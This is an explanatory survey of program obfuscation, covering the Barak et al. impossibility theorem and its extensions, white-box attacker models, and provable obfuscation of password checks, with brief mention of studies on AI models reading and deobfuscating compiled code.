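# Program obfuscation: the impossibility theorem, white-box cryptography, and secrets hidden in software and AI models

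## What program obfuscation is and whom it must resist

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it does the same job but people and analysis tools cannot make sense of it. Companies use it to protect video players, payment apps and proprietary algorithms, and malware writers use it to slow down the analysts who study their code. It is also a branch of theoretical cryptography, in which researchers study how much any such rewriting could hide. Both practitioners and theorists assume that someone has to hand over a working program to a recipient they do not trust.

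### A program with a key inside

*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) illustrates the problem with a few lines of code. The owner of an encrypted mailbox is going on vacation while one project still needs attention, so the owner writes a small filter that contains the secret decryption key as a constant and gives it to a colleague. The filter decrypts any message she feeds it and searches the text for "Foosball table". If the phrase occurs, the filter returns the message; otherwise it returns a notice that the email is private.

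If she receives the plain source code, she can read the key, 32 hexadecimal digits near the top, and use it to decrypt the rest of the mailbox. An obfuscator is a compiler meant to prevent this. It takes a program P and outputs a program P′ that gives the same output on every input but is supposed to be unintelligible.

Because P′ must behave like P, no obfuscator can hide what P's behaviour reveals. Barak points out that a program that outputs its author's credit card number on input 0 will still do so after any rewriting. A card number in a comment should disappear, because it has no effect on behaviour. The filter's key is a harder case, since every run depends on it but no run prints it. The search phrase is easier to find. If the mail uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt, the colleague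 can find the phrase without reading any code. She takes one message that passes the filter, cuts a piece out, encrypts the rest and runs the filter again, repeating this until she has worked out the phrase.

Theorists usually write the program as a circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates with inputs of a fixed length. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) set two requirements for an obfuscator O in addition to secrecy. The output O(C) must compute the same function as the circuit C, and its size must be at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C and p is some fixed polynomial. Without the size limit, an obfuscator could output the complete table of inputs and outputs, which contains nothing except the program's behaviour but has 2^128 rows for 128-bit inputs.

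The attacker must also have limited computing time. With unlimited time, the colleague could test all 2^128 possible keys against a few messages that the filter has already decrypted for her. At 10^18 guesses a second, this would take about ten trillion years, so cryptographers ignore it. They call an attacker efficient, or polynomial-time, if the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^3. They also allow the attacker a negligible chance of success, meaning that for every polynomial p, the chance falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, a single guess at an n-bit key succeeds with negligible probability 2^−n.

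A one-way function f is easy to compute but infeasible for an efficient attacker to invert. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, illustrated the idea with login passwords. The computer stores f(PW) instead of the password PW. At each login, it applies f to what the user types and compares the result with the stored value. Diffie and Hellman allowed about a million instructions for computing f and wanted inversion to take at least 10^30, so that someone who stole the password file could not recover a password from it.

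Anyone with the key to a pseudorandom function can compute the function quickly, but its outputs look like those of a truly random function to an efficient observer who lacks the key and can only ask for values. Such functions are a severe test for an obfuscator because running them reveals almost nothing, yet any program that computes them must contain the key or its equivalent.

### What the attacker can see

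If the filter runs on the owner's server and the colleague sends it messages over a network, she has black-box access, meaning she can only choose inputs and see outputs. Cryptographers traditionally judged ciphers in this setting, according to *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019). In the late 1990s Kocher and co-workers pointed out that real devices reveal more, because the time and electricity a chip uses can depend on the secret it is processing. An attacker who has the filter on a smart card and measures its running time or power use has grey-box access.

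Two 2002 papers by Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot introduced the white-box attacker. This attacker may own the device the program runs on, and so can read the code, inspect and alter memory, and change intermediate results during a run. The colleague is in this position once she has the filter as a file on her own laptop. People who work on practical software protection call attacks of this kind "man-at-the-end" attacks. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (De Sutter, 2025) lists debuggers, disassemblers, emulators and custom operating systems among the attacker's tools. Perfect protection, which cryptographers call virtual black-box obfuscation, would let the attacker learn no more from the code than from black-box access to it.

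Hardware can remove some of the white-box attacker's powers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that is meant to be unreadable even to the device's owner. If the filter runs inside a TEE, and the filter's owner delivers the key there without exposing it on the way, the colleague can only send inputs, receive outputs, and observe whatever the chip leaks through its timing and power use. The code no longer has to be unreadable, but the key's secrecy now depends on the chip and its manufacturer.

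A designer can also leave most of the program in ordinary memory and tie it to a secret component in the device, so that a copy will not run on another device. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, call this hardware-binding and found that it changes what is possible in principle. They built a contrived encryption scheme that is secure against black-box attackers, but an efficient attacker can extract its key from any software-only version. Designers can use the same scheme securely with hardware-binding.

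### Four things an attacker may want

So far the colleague has wanted the key. She might instead want to understand the algorithm, remove a check, or copy the whole program, and a defence against one of these aims can be useless against another.

Suppose the decryption routine hides its key perfectly, but the rest of the filter is ordinary code. The colleague can find the instruction that decides whether to return a message and overwrite it so that the answer is always yes. She can then read the entire mailbox without learning the key. Now suppose the owner has made the filter tamper-proof, so that any change stops it from working, but has left the code readable. The colleague can't change the check, but she can read the key and decrypt the mail with her own software.

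The original filter's phrase search is hardly an algorithm worth stealing. If it were replaced with a classifier that took years to develop, a competitor might want only the classifier. Hiding the key would not stop the competitor from studying the classifier and rebuilding it. Conversely, a key can stay secret even when the algorithm is public, as with standard ciphers, whose users rely on the key alone.

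No obfuscator can by itself prevent a program from being copied. Even if the whole filter, including its check, were a perfect black box, the colleague could send the file to an outsider, who could then read any foosball email they obtained. In this attack, called code lifting, the attacker uses the protected program as it is and never learns the secret inside. Barak and colleagues observe that anyone who has an obfuscated program can make a working copy of it, whereas someone with only black-box access to a function that is hard to learn from queries cannot.

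Commercial programs that contain hidden keys can be misused without extracting the key. A subscriber to a film service can pass on the complete decryption program without finding the key, and malware on a phone can copy a payment app to a thief's device. Alpirez Bock and colleagues concluded in 2020 that protecting only against key extraction gives no meaningful security in most such uses, and that even virtual black-box obfuscation would not be enough to prevent misuse.

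An older classification, in *Watermarking, tamper-proofing, and obfuscation* (Collberg and Thomborson, 2002), matches each defence to an attack. Obfuscation defends against reverse engineering, tamper-proofing against unauthorised changes, and watermarking against piracy. A watermark lets the seller trace where a copy came from, but it does not prevent copying.

In a large application, the attacker also has to find the relevant code before doing anything with it, and some researchers count locating data and locating functions as separate goals. De Sutter, drawing on experiments with professional security testers, reports that attackers often work around a protection instead of undoing it, much as the colleague did when she overwrote the check and left the key alone.

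### Where the hope came from

The idea that a compiler might hide secrets is as old as public-key cryptography. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman wanted an encryption algorithm that could be published without revealing how to decrypt. Their worked example, which encrypted by multiplying by a matrix, was by their own account useless, because inverting an n-by-n matrix takes only about n times as long as using it. As a "more practical approach" they proposed to exploit the difficulty of reading other people's machine code. A "one-way compiler" would translate a clear program into an incomprehensible one, adding unneeded variables and statements to confuse the reader. One could then put a secret key into an ordinary encryption program, compile it and publish the result, so that anyone could encrypt but nobody could work out how to decrypt. They thought such compilers might be possible, partly because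 it was acceptable for the output to be large and slow.

Public-key encryption soon came from number theory instead of the compiler, but the intuition survived. Barak and colleagues write that any programmer knows that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Barak gives a Python program of about ten lines that prints "Hello world!" if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Predicting what the program will do therefore requires settling a question from the eighteenth century. More generally, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program.

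The general difficulty of analysing programs does not show that a program can hide a secret safely. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but an attacker needs to analyse only one. Barak and colleagues themselves called the inference from hard-to-analyse programs to obfuscators "highly speculative".

The everyday version of the argument has also weakened recently, because reading unfamiliar code no longer takes a scarce human expert. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models a standard disassembler, but no means of running the code, and two compact compiled programs that human analysts had already worked through. They scored each write-up on seven points of understanding. On both programs, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the top human group or higher, and they were much faster. Program size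 is still an obstacle, because the strong models load large parts of a program into memory at once. Among 4,000 real-world programs, the share too big for a window of a million tokens (word fragments) was between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group.

Deliberate scrambling makes the task harder but not impossible. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested models on programs processed with six common obfuscating transformations. Under severe obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still preserved about 63% of the original meaning by the benchmark's own measure. DeepSeek-R1 and two other models in the test, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are well behind current models, so the figure probably understates what an attacker can now do.

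### Heuristic and cryptographic obfuscation

In the lecture slides *Program Obfuscation*, the cryptographer Canetti shows two C programs that print the primes below 100. One is a simple loop that a beginner might write. The other has variables named only with underscores and a single function that calls itself through many nested conditions. The second is unpleasant to read, but a patient reader can work it out. Obfuscation like this, which makes code harder to understand but doesn't guarantee that a reader will fail, is called heuristic. Nearly all commercial obfuscation is heuristic, including code virtualization, which translates a program into a custom language run by an interpreter shipped with it, and white-box versions of the standard cipher AES, which spread a key across lookup tables.

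Heuristic obfuscation makes attacks more expensive. Green (2014), in *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software*, describes most of it as roadblocks meant to slow reverse engineers until they give up. De Sutter, who works on practical protection, assumes that a white-box attacker with enough time and resources will always succeed. The defender therefore tries to make the attack cost more than it earns. That can be sensible for a football broadcast, which loses its value by the next morning, but it is a poor aim for a key that must stay secret for ten years. The cost of an attack is also hard to estimate. Researchers have discussed for decades how much a transformation confuses people and how well it withstands automatic tools, but according to De Sutter they have no agreed way to measure either. The cost can drop suddenly if someone publishes a tool that undoes a protection, because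 everyone else can then use it.

Cryptographic obfuscation aims instead to make reverse engineering as infeasible as reading a well-encrypted message without the key, in Barak's comparison. The designer has to define exactly what the attacker must not learn, then prove that any efficient attacker who learns it could also solve a stated mathematical problem, such as factoring large integers. The proof depends on the assumption that this problem is hard. Nobody can yet do without such assumptions, since an unconditional proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. But the assumption is public, and mathematicians can attack it directly without first analyzing anyone's code.

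De Sutter judges the cryptographic methods still far from ready for general use. Obfuscation also has a theoretical limit, since Barak, Goldreich and five co-authors proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box.

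## The proof that no obfuscator works for every program

To prove that virtual black boxes are impossible in general, Barak and colleagues first defined them precisely. Their definition compares an attacker who holds the obfuscated code with a simulator, an algorithm whose only access to the original program is to choose inputs and see the outputs. If, for every attacker, some simulator does about as well, then holding the code gives an attacker little or no advantage.

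### The definition

An obfuscator O has virtual black-box (VBB) security if, for every efficient attacker A, there are an efficient simulator S and a negligible function ε such that every circuit C of size n satisfies

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(n) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

A(O(C)) is the attacker's output after reading the obfuscated code. S^C(n) is the output of a simulator that is given the size of C and can query C, but cannot read its code. In the mailbox example, A is the colleague with the filter on her laptop, and S is the same colleague when the filter runs on the owner's server.

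Both A and S output a single bit, which we can read as the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is the first bit of the key 1?" Barak and colleagues chose one bit because allowing longer outputs would make VBB obfuscation trivially impossible. A could output a copy of the obfuscated program, and S often couldn't produce one from black-box access alone. Requiring only one bit makes the obfuscator's task as easy as possible, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

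### Two programs that give each other away

The proof starts with two programs. Choose two random 128-bit strings, a and b, and keep both secret.

- C(x) outputs b if x = a, and 128 zeros otherwise.
- D(E) takes the code of a program E as its input. It outputs 1 if E(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

C works like a password check that returns a secret value b when given the secret password a. D contains both secrets. It takes any program as input, runs that program on a, and checks whether the output is b.

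Suppose an attacker receives obfuscated versions C′ and D′. The attacker can run D′ with the code of C′ as its input, without understanding either program. Since C′ maps a to b, as C does, D′ outputs 1, as D would. Now replace C with a program Z that outputs zeros on every input. When the attacker feeds the obfuscated Z to D′, the output is 0, unless b happens to be all zeros, which has probability 2^−128. The attacker can therefore tell from a single run whether the obfuscated program is C or Z.

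Someone with only black-box access has to guess. C and Z differ only on input a, and each query to C has a 2^−128 chance of being a. Access to D barely helps, because D takes a program as input, and any program the guesser writes without knowing the secrets has a 2^−128 chance of mapping a to b. If the guesser makes 2^40 queries (about 1.1 trillion, or 13 days at a million a second), the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2^40 × 2^−128 = 2^−88, or about one in 3 × 10^26.

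When Z replaces C, the attacker's probability of outputting 1 falls from 1 to 2^−128, while the simulator's changes by at most 2^−88. The two probabilities must therefore differ by almost one half or more in at least one of the two cases, which contradicts the definition because it allows only a negligible difference. The argument assumes only that the obfuscator's output behaves correctly and is not too large or slow, so it applies regardless of how the obfuscator works.

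D runs whatever program it receives, and that program might never stop, so D has to cut it off after a fixed number of steps. C is fast and the obfuscator can slow it down at most polynomially, so the designer can set a limit that always lets C′ finish.

Barak and colleagues trace all their impossibility proofs to one difference between having a program and having black-box access to it. A program is a short description of a function that can be given to other programs as input, while black-box access supplies only individual values of the function. The difference disappears if someone can learn the function exactly from a few queries, because they can then write a program for it. Such functions are trivial to obfuscate because the obfuscator can learn the function by querying it and output the program it has learned.

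### Joining the two programs

The definition concerns one obfuscated program, so Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program F with a selector bit, where F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x). Anyone who holds the obfuscated F′ can fix the selector at 0 and then at 1 to get working copies of both C and D, and feed one to the other as before. Black-box access to F gives the guesser nothing beyond black-box access to C and D separately.

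Block (2026), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a more compact version with a third secret, c. The program P(x) outputs b if x = a. It outputs c if x, read as a program, produces b on input a. Otherwise it outputs an error symbol. An attacker with the obfuscated program P′ runs P′ on its own code. Since P′(a) = b, this run outputs c, and the attacker has recovered an entire secret. A black-box query can now succeed in two ways, by equalling a or by being a program that maps a to b, so Block bounds the chance of success after q queries by 2q/2^λ for λ-bit secrets. For 2^40 queries and 128-bit secrets, the bound is 2^−87.

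### Why circuits need another step

The self-feeding trick works for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, and an obfuscated circuit is usually too large to fit into its own input.

Suppose D accepts 10,000 bits. The joint circuit F then has size at least 10,000, and an obfuscator that squares the size of every circuit would turn it into one of size at least 100 million. Widening D to accept 100 million bits would make F larger too, and its obfuscated version would grow to at least 10^16. However wide D is, the obfuscated F is too large for it to accept. If the obfuscator processes C and D separately, the size of C′ doesn't depend on D, so the designer can make D wide enough in advance.

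Barak and colleagues solved the problem by letting D test a circuit one gate at a time. Their new D contains a secret encryption key K as well as a and b, and it performs three operations:

- It gives out encryptions of the individual bits of a.
- It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, decrypts the bits, applies the operation, and returns the result encrypted.
- It takes 128 encrypted bits and outputs a if they decrypt to b.

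The attacker who holds C′ first asks for the encrypted bits of a, then goes through C′ gate by gate, using D to compute each gate's output in encrypted form. Because C′(a) = b, the result is an encryption of b. The attacker submits it and receives a. If C′ has a million gates, the attack takes about a million calls to D, each on a small input. To tell C from Z, the attacker runs the circuit on the recovered a and checks whether the output is non-zero.

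A guesser with black-box access can call the same three operations, but it doesn't have C's gates to work through. The black box for C accepts only an unencrypted 128-bit input, and the guesser has the value a only in encrypted form.

This argument needs an encryption scheme that stays secure even though D computes on encrypted bits for anyone who asks. Barak and colleagues used a standard one, in which the encryption of a bit m is the pair (r, f_K(r) ⊕ m), where r is random, f_K is a pseudorandom function with one-bit output, and ⊕ is exclusive-or. To prove that it is secure enough, they imagined replacing D's encrypted answers with encryptions of 0, one at a time. If a guesser noticed any replacement, they could distinguish encryptions of 1 from encryptions of 0, which the scheme makes infeasible. After all the replacements, these answers are all encryptions of 0, so they cannot help the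 guesser find a.

A modern proof can leave the computing service out of the program, because fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone with the public key compute on encrypted data without being able to decrypt it. The attacker does the encrypted computation alone, so Block's circuit only has to supply an encryption of a, output b on input a, and output c on an encryption of b. In 2001 nobody knew whether such encryption existed. Barak credits Gentry with the first plausible construction, in 2009.

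The circuit proof assumes that one-way functions exist, since the encryption scheme depends on them. For efficient obfuscators, Barak and colleagues removed this assumption with a short argument about circuits that output a secret bit on one secret input and 0 on all others. If an efficient VBB obfuscator existed, obfuscating these circuits would be a one-way function, because anyone who could reverse it would learn the secret bit. But if one-way functions exist, no VBB obfuscator works for all circuits. So an efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits cannot exist, whether or not one-way functions do.

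### How far the result extends

Barak and colleagues also built circuits whose entire source code can be recovered from any circuit with the same behaviour. They added a third part to C and D that, given the input a, outputs a complete description of D and another secret string c. An attacker with an obfuscated version can find a as before, use it to obtain everything else, and rebuild the original. This takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the obfuscated program. With black-box access, no efficient algorithm can even distinguish c from a random string.

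The attack works on every program with the right behaviour, regardless of how it was made, so even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time fails. It would fail even if it only had to hide one agreed bit of c from one known attacker, and only for a non-negligible fraction of these circuits.

Allowing the obfuscated program to make occasional mistakes does not help much. Suppose the program may be wrong on any given input with a small probability ε, taken over the obfuscator's random choices. The simple attack can then fail, because an obfuscator could be designed to predict which encrypted bits the attacker will submit for a particular circuit and corrupt exactly those answers. Barak and colleagues changed D so that the attacker can make every encryption freshly random. Each query then depends on the circuit only through two hidden bits and one of 16 logical operations. This gives 64 combinations,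 so the answer is wrong with probability at most 64ε.

The original proof did not rule out a looser kind of approximation, in which the obfuscated program only has to be right on most inputs drawn from some distribution. In *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, Bitansky and Paneth later proved that this is also impossible in general, assuming that trapdoor permutations exist. A trapdoor permutation is a function that rearranges its set of inputs and is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret.

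The impossibility result also holds for some simple classes of circuits. If factoring certain large integers is hard, some unobfuscatable circuits have constant depth and are built from threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. These circuits are about as complex as pseudorandom functions, so a class too simple to contain them also excludes much useful cryptography.

Barak and colleagues then showed that some ordinary-looking cryptographic schemes are unobfuscatable. Their construction of such a signature scheme combines any secure signature scheme with a circuit U from the unobfuscatable family, which has a hidden string c. The new signature on a message m consists of the ordinary signature, the value U(m), and the signing key combined with c by exclusive-or. The verifier checks only the ordinary signature. Someone who sees only signatures cannot separate the key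 from c, because c looks random. But anyone who holds a program that signs can extract a working copy of U from it, rebuild U's source code, read c and recover the signing key.

Similar constructions produce secure private-key encryption schemes, message authentication codes and pseudorandom functions whose keys anyone can compute from any program that implements them. Diffie and Hellman's "one-way compiler" therefore cannot turn every secure cipher into a public-key scheme. It could still work for some ciphers, since every public-key scheme is in effect a cipher whose encryption program is safe to publish.

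The theorem also weakens the argument that programs should be easy to obfuscate because they are hard to analyse. A scaled-down version of Rice's theorem would mean that any fact about a circuit's behaviour that is easy to decide from its code is also easy to decide by querying it. If one-way functions exist, this is false for some restricted sets of circuits, such as those equivalent to the unobfuscatable ones. When Barak and colleagues published the journal version of their paper, it was still unknown whether this holds for properties of all circuits.

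An obfuscator can work for every program if it can use an outside oracle that stores the programs. Barak and colleagues described an imaginary world in which an oracle assigns each program a random label and runs the program for anyone who submits the label and an input. The label is then a perfect obfuscation, and the arrangement is similar to keeping the program on a trusted server. An oracle that only supplies randomness is not enough. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth extended the impossibility to obfuscators and programs that can call an ideal random function, or a random permutation that they can also run backwards.

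### Attackers who know something else

The definition above assumes that the attacker has only the obfuscated program. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that this assumption almost never holds. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her mail about travel, and a month later another that decrypts only her mail about recruiting. Both contain the same key, and Bob can study them together. A useful security guarantee would have to cover what he can learn from the pair.

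They therefore gave both the attacker and the simulator an extra string, called auxiliary input. This string may depend on the particular program, as Alice's second filter does, or be independent of it. For example, suppose Bob also works for Carol, who has her own key. When he studies Alice's obfuscated program, one from Carol is independent auxiliary input.

Goldwasser and Kalai's impossibility proof for dependent input in effect moves program D out of the obfuscated program and into the extra string. The proof uses a pseudorandom function and a fixed list of a million inputs, with one output bit for each. A circuit with a 100,000-bit description cannot reproduce a million truly random bits, except with vanishingly small probability. If someone with black-box access could write a circuit that small for the pseudorandom outputs, they could tell those outputs from random bits, so writing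 one must be infeasible. But the obfuscated program is a fairly small circuit that gives all the right outputs. The extra string is a second obfuscated program, which releases a secret bit only to someone who submits a small circuit with the correct outputs on the whole list. The attacker can submit the obfuscated program and get the bit, but the simulator has only black-box access and so cannot feasibly produce a circuit to submit.

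The argument applies to any family of functions with "super-polynomial pseudo-entropy", meaning that its outputs on some list of inputs appear to contain more randomness than a small circuit could store. All pseudorandom functions qualify, as do secure encryption schemes and randomised signature schemes if they generate their random choices with a secret pseudorandom function. People use these families in practice, but Goldwasser and Kalai's result for them was conditional, because the second program must also be secure against an attacker with extra information. They proved that either this releasing program or every family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy is impossible to obfuscate with dependent auxiliary input.

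The result for independent input needs no unproven assumption, but it covers fewer programs. It applies to functions that return a value only when given the solution to an associated puzzle. One example is a certification program that signs a user's identity only if the user proves ownership of it. The puzzles must come from an NP-complete problem, which is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

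*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extended both results using indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker form of obfuscation that hides which of two equally large programs with identical behaviour was obfuscated. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for all circuits, then no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has a VBB obfuscator that is secure with auxiliary input, even when the auxiliary input is independent of the program.

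The original definition guarantees that a simulator exists for each attacker but gives no way to find it. If someone broke a system that relied on an obfuscated program, the system's designer might know that a matching black-box attack existed but be unable to produce it. A stronger definition requires a universal simulator that can imitate any attacker given its code. Bitansky and colleagues proved that this definition is equivalent to security with auxiliary input, so it cannot be met for the same families under the same assumption.

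These proofs don't give a way to extract the key from an obfuscated cipher. In the proof for dependent auxiliary input, the attacker can recover any chosen secret about the function, including bits of its key, but only because someone who already knew that secret locked it inside the input. In the proof for independent auxiliary input, the attacker learns a value computed from the function's outputs. The results show that VBB security with auxiliary input is too strong a guarantee for these families, but a weaker one, such as keeping the key hidden, might still be achievable.

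### Obfuscating programs as quantum states

All these proofs assume that the obfuscated program is ordinary code, which an attacker can copy, run repeatedly and take apart. An obfuscator might instead output a quantum state, which the user would receive with a public procedure for running it on an input. The state might be harder to exploit than code, because measuring it can destroy the information it holds.

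In *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016), Alagic and Fefferman tried to extend the 2001 proof to programs obfuscated into quantum states but met two obstacles. Running such a state requires quantum operations, so the attacker has to perform quantum computations on encrypted data. The attack also uses the obfuscated program many times, and a quantum state might not survive its first use. Their impossibility result therefore covered only quantum circuits obfuscated into reusable states.

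Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues (2020) removed both restrictions in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits*. They assumed that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve the learning-with-errors problem, which asks for a secret list of numbers given many linear equations with small random errors. That assumption makes quantum fully homomorphic encryption possible, so the attacker can do the encrypted computation without help from the program. The attacker can also reuse the state, because an ordinary circuit always gives the same output for the same input. The attacker copies that output and runs the procedure backwards, which restores the state almost perfectly.

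This reversal can fail when the attacker runs the state on encrypted data, because the result may be a mixture of many different encryptions of the same answer. Alagic and colleagues therefore arranged the attack so that this step comes last, after which the attacker no longer needs the state. Before this step, the attacker obtains from the program, and stores, a small classical tool that recognises encryptions of b. Their paper leaves open whether quantum states could hide some programs that ordinary code cannot.

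### Are the counterexamples too contrived to matter?

Hardly anyone would write a program that tests other programs for a secret input-output pair, or one that computes on encryptions of its own password. As early as March 2002, *crypto question* (Daw, 2002), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quoted a contributor who pointed out that the impossibility result "doesn't necessarily apply" to the programs people want to obfuscate in practice.

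Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived" and say this is usual for impossibility results. Alagic and colleagues use the same words about both their own circuits and the 2001 ones. Barak and colleagues still call the VBB approach to general-purpose obfuscators "inherently flawed", and argue that any replacement definition must at least allow for the existence of unobfuscatable functions.

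Their reply is convincing against anyone who sells or proposes a universal obfuscator. If a tool is supposed to make every program a virtual black box, one counterexample refutes the claim, however strange it looks. The vendor can't save the claim by limiting the tool to programs below some level of complexity, because the counterexample can be implemented in very shallow circuits. The unobfuscatable signature and encryption schemes are artificial too, but they meet the standard definitions of security, so a customer who checked only that a scheme was secure wouldn't know that obfuscating it would expose the key.

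The objection is valid against anyone who uses the 2001 theorem to argue that a particular product must fail. The results with auxiliary input are closer to practice because they cover whole families of standard cryptographic functions. However, they use a stricter definition of obfuscation, so they do not prove that the original VBB definition cannot be met for those functions.

### What remains possible

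The theorem states that one family of circuits defeats every obfuscator, but not that every useful family does. The proof does not apply to AES, a family of programs with one member for each key, because AES has no part that plays the role of D. An attacker could cut an obfuscated AES program into 128-bit blocks and feed them back into it, but would get only ciphertext.

The theorem leaves open whether someone could write an AES program that reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour, but it gives no reason to believe that anyone can. The question is also hard to state precisely, because the VBB definition describes what happens as programs and keys grow, while an AES-128 key always has 128 bits. A useful guarantee for AES would have to specify how much computation an attack requires, for example at least 2^100 steps to extract the key.

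Barak and colleagues also stress that a program might be unintelligible in some other precise sense. Their paper proposes indistinguishability obfuscation, which their proof does not rule out. The source code of an unobfuscatable circuit can be recovered from any equivalent program, and indistinguishability obfuscation is not required to hide what all equivalent programs reveal. They also left open whether obfuscation is possible for programs that take no real input and only produce random samples from some distribution. The obfuscator would have to hide how the program generates the samples. The attack with C and D does not apply to these programs because it feeds one program to another as input.

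Obfuscators are also possible for restricted families of programs, provided the family is defined by what its programs do and not just by their complexity. For example, program C on its own is little more than a password check, and cryptographers can obfuscate such checks under suitable assumptions. C becomes impossible to hide only when the attacker also has D.

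## Programs that can be made into black boxes

The easiest programs to obfuscate are those whose behaviour already reveals everything about them. Suppose a program contains a secret set of positions in a 128-bit input, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. Anyone who can run it can learn the set with 128 queries, each containing a single 1 in a different position, so reading the code would reveal nothing more.

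In *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) call functions that can be learned from queries trivially obfuscatable. They use these functions to show that an obfuscator cannot, in general, process a program piece by piece. Any single layer of threshold gates can be learned from queries, but if factoring is hard, a circuit with a fixed number of these layers can compute the unobfuscatable functions of the impossibility theorem.

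*On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) proved that if the simulator had to imitate the obfuscated code itself, only learnable functions could be obfuscated. The VBB definition requires the simulator to imitate only a one-bit answer about the code, so programs with a secret that nobody can find by querying may still be obfuscatable.

### Password checks

A point function outputs 1 on a single secret input α and 0 on every other input, like a program that accepts one password. If the program stores α in plaintext, an attacker can read it, so login systems store a hash of the password instead, as in Diffie and Hellman's example.

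Lynn and colleagues proved that this old practice is a VBB obfuscation if the hash function behaves like a random oracle, an idealised public function R that returns an independent random string for each new input. For a k-bit password α, the program stores the 2k-bit value r = R(α) and accepts x if R(x) = r. Each wrong password has a 2^−2k chance of matching r. There are fewer than 2^k wrong passwords, so the chance that the program accepts any of them is below 2^−k.

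Lynn and colleagues proved secrecy by building a simulator that isn't given α. It gives the attacker's algorithm a random string r in place of the stored hash and answers the algorithm's calls to R itself. When the algorithm calls R(q), the simulator submits q to the real password check. It returns r if the check accepts q and a fresh random string otherwise. The attacker's algorithm receives exactly what it would receive with the real program, so the stored hash is useful only for testing guesses.

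If two programs store plain hashes of the same password, anyone who reads their code can tell that the passwords match, which they could not learn from black-box access to both programs. Designers can prevent this by hashing each password together with a fresh random string, usually called a salt, and storing the salt beside the hash.

Real hash functions are not random oracles. Canetti had already proposed, in *Towards realizing random oracles* (1997), to replace the oracle with a randomised hash function that hides all partial information about its input. Wee built one from a permutation π of the n-bit strings that is extremely hard to invert. The assumption is that for every polynomial p there is a polynomial q such that every circuit A of size p(n) satisfies

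Pr[A(π(x)) = x] ≤ q(n)/2^n,

where x is a random n-bit string. In other words, an efficient attacker can invert π on at most a polynomial number of the 2^n possible values. The usual definition of a one-way function is much weaker. It would allow an attacker to invert 2^(n/2) values, which is a negligible fraction of the total but an enormous number of unsafe passwords.

Wee's obfuscator applies π to the password repeatedly, producing a chain of 3n strings that starts with the password. For each string, it chooses a random set of positions and records whether the bits in those positions contain an odd number of 1s. The program stores the sets and the recorded bits, and repeats the calculation on whatever the user enters. The assumption implies that any one attacker can tell these records from random bits for only a short list of passwords. The simulator has this list built in and tries every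 password on it. If one works, the simulator makes a genuine obfuscation and gives it to the attacker's algorithm. Otherwise, it gives the algorithm random bits.

Wee's guarantee is slightly weaker than the original definition because the simulator must grow as the required accuracy increases. Wee had no strong intuition about whether the assumption is true, but showed that a random permutation would satisfy it and that obfuscators of this kind need something similar. An unexpectedly fast algorithm for circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1, would rule out point-function obfuscation. An attacker could use it to check whether the obfuscated program accepts a password that begins with 1.

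Goldwasser and Kalai proved that any obfuscator for point functions remains secure if the attacker has extra information unrelated to the password. They thought Wee's obfuscator was unlikely to remain secure if the extra information depended on the password.

### Why guessable passwords still fail

None of these results protects a weak password. VBB security guarantees only that the code is no more useful than black-box access, and someone with black-box access can guess. Guessing a four-digit PIN takes at most 10,000 attempts. A server can lock the account after three failures, but nobody can limit the attempts on a copy the attacker holds. At a million guesses a second, trying ten million common passwords takes ten seconds.

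Security depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the password rather than on the password's length. Cryptographers measure this uncertainty by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. If one user in 1,024 chooses the same 30-character song lyric and no other password is more common, the passwords have only 10 bits of min-entropy.

A program that checks a password can also release a message when the password is correct. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk describe this as a strong form of encryption, in which learning anything about the message essentially requires finding the key by exhaustive search. In the version by Lynn and colleagues, the program splits a long hash of the password into two parts. It stores the first part, to check the password, and the exclusive-or of the message and the second part. An attacker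 who overwrites the check still needs the second part of the hash to recover the message.

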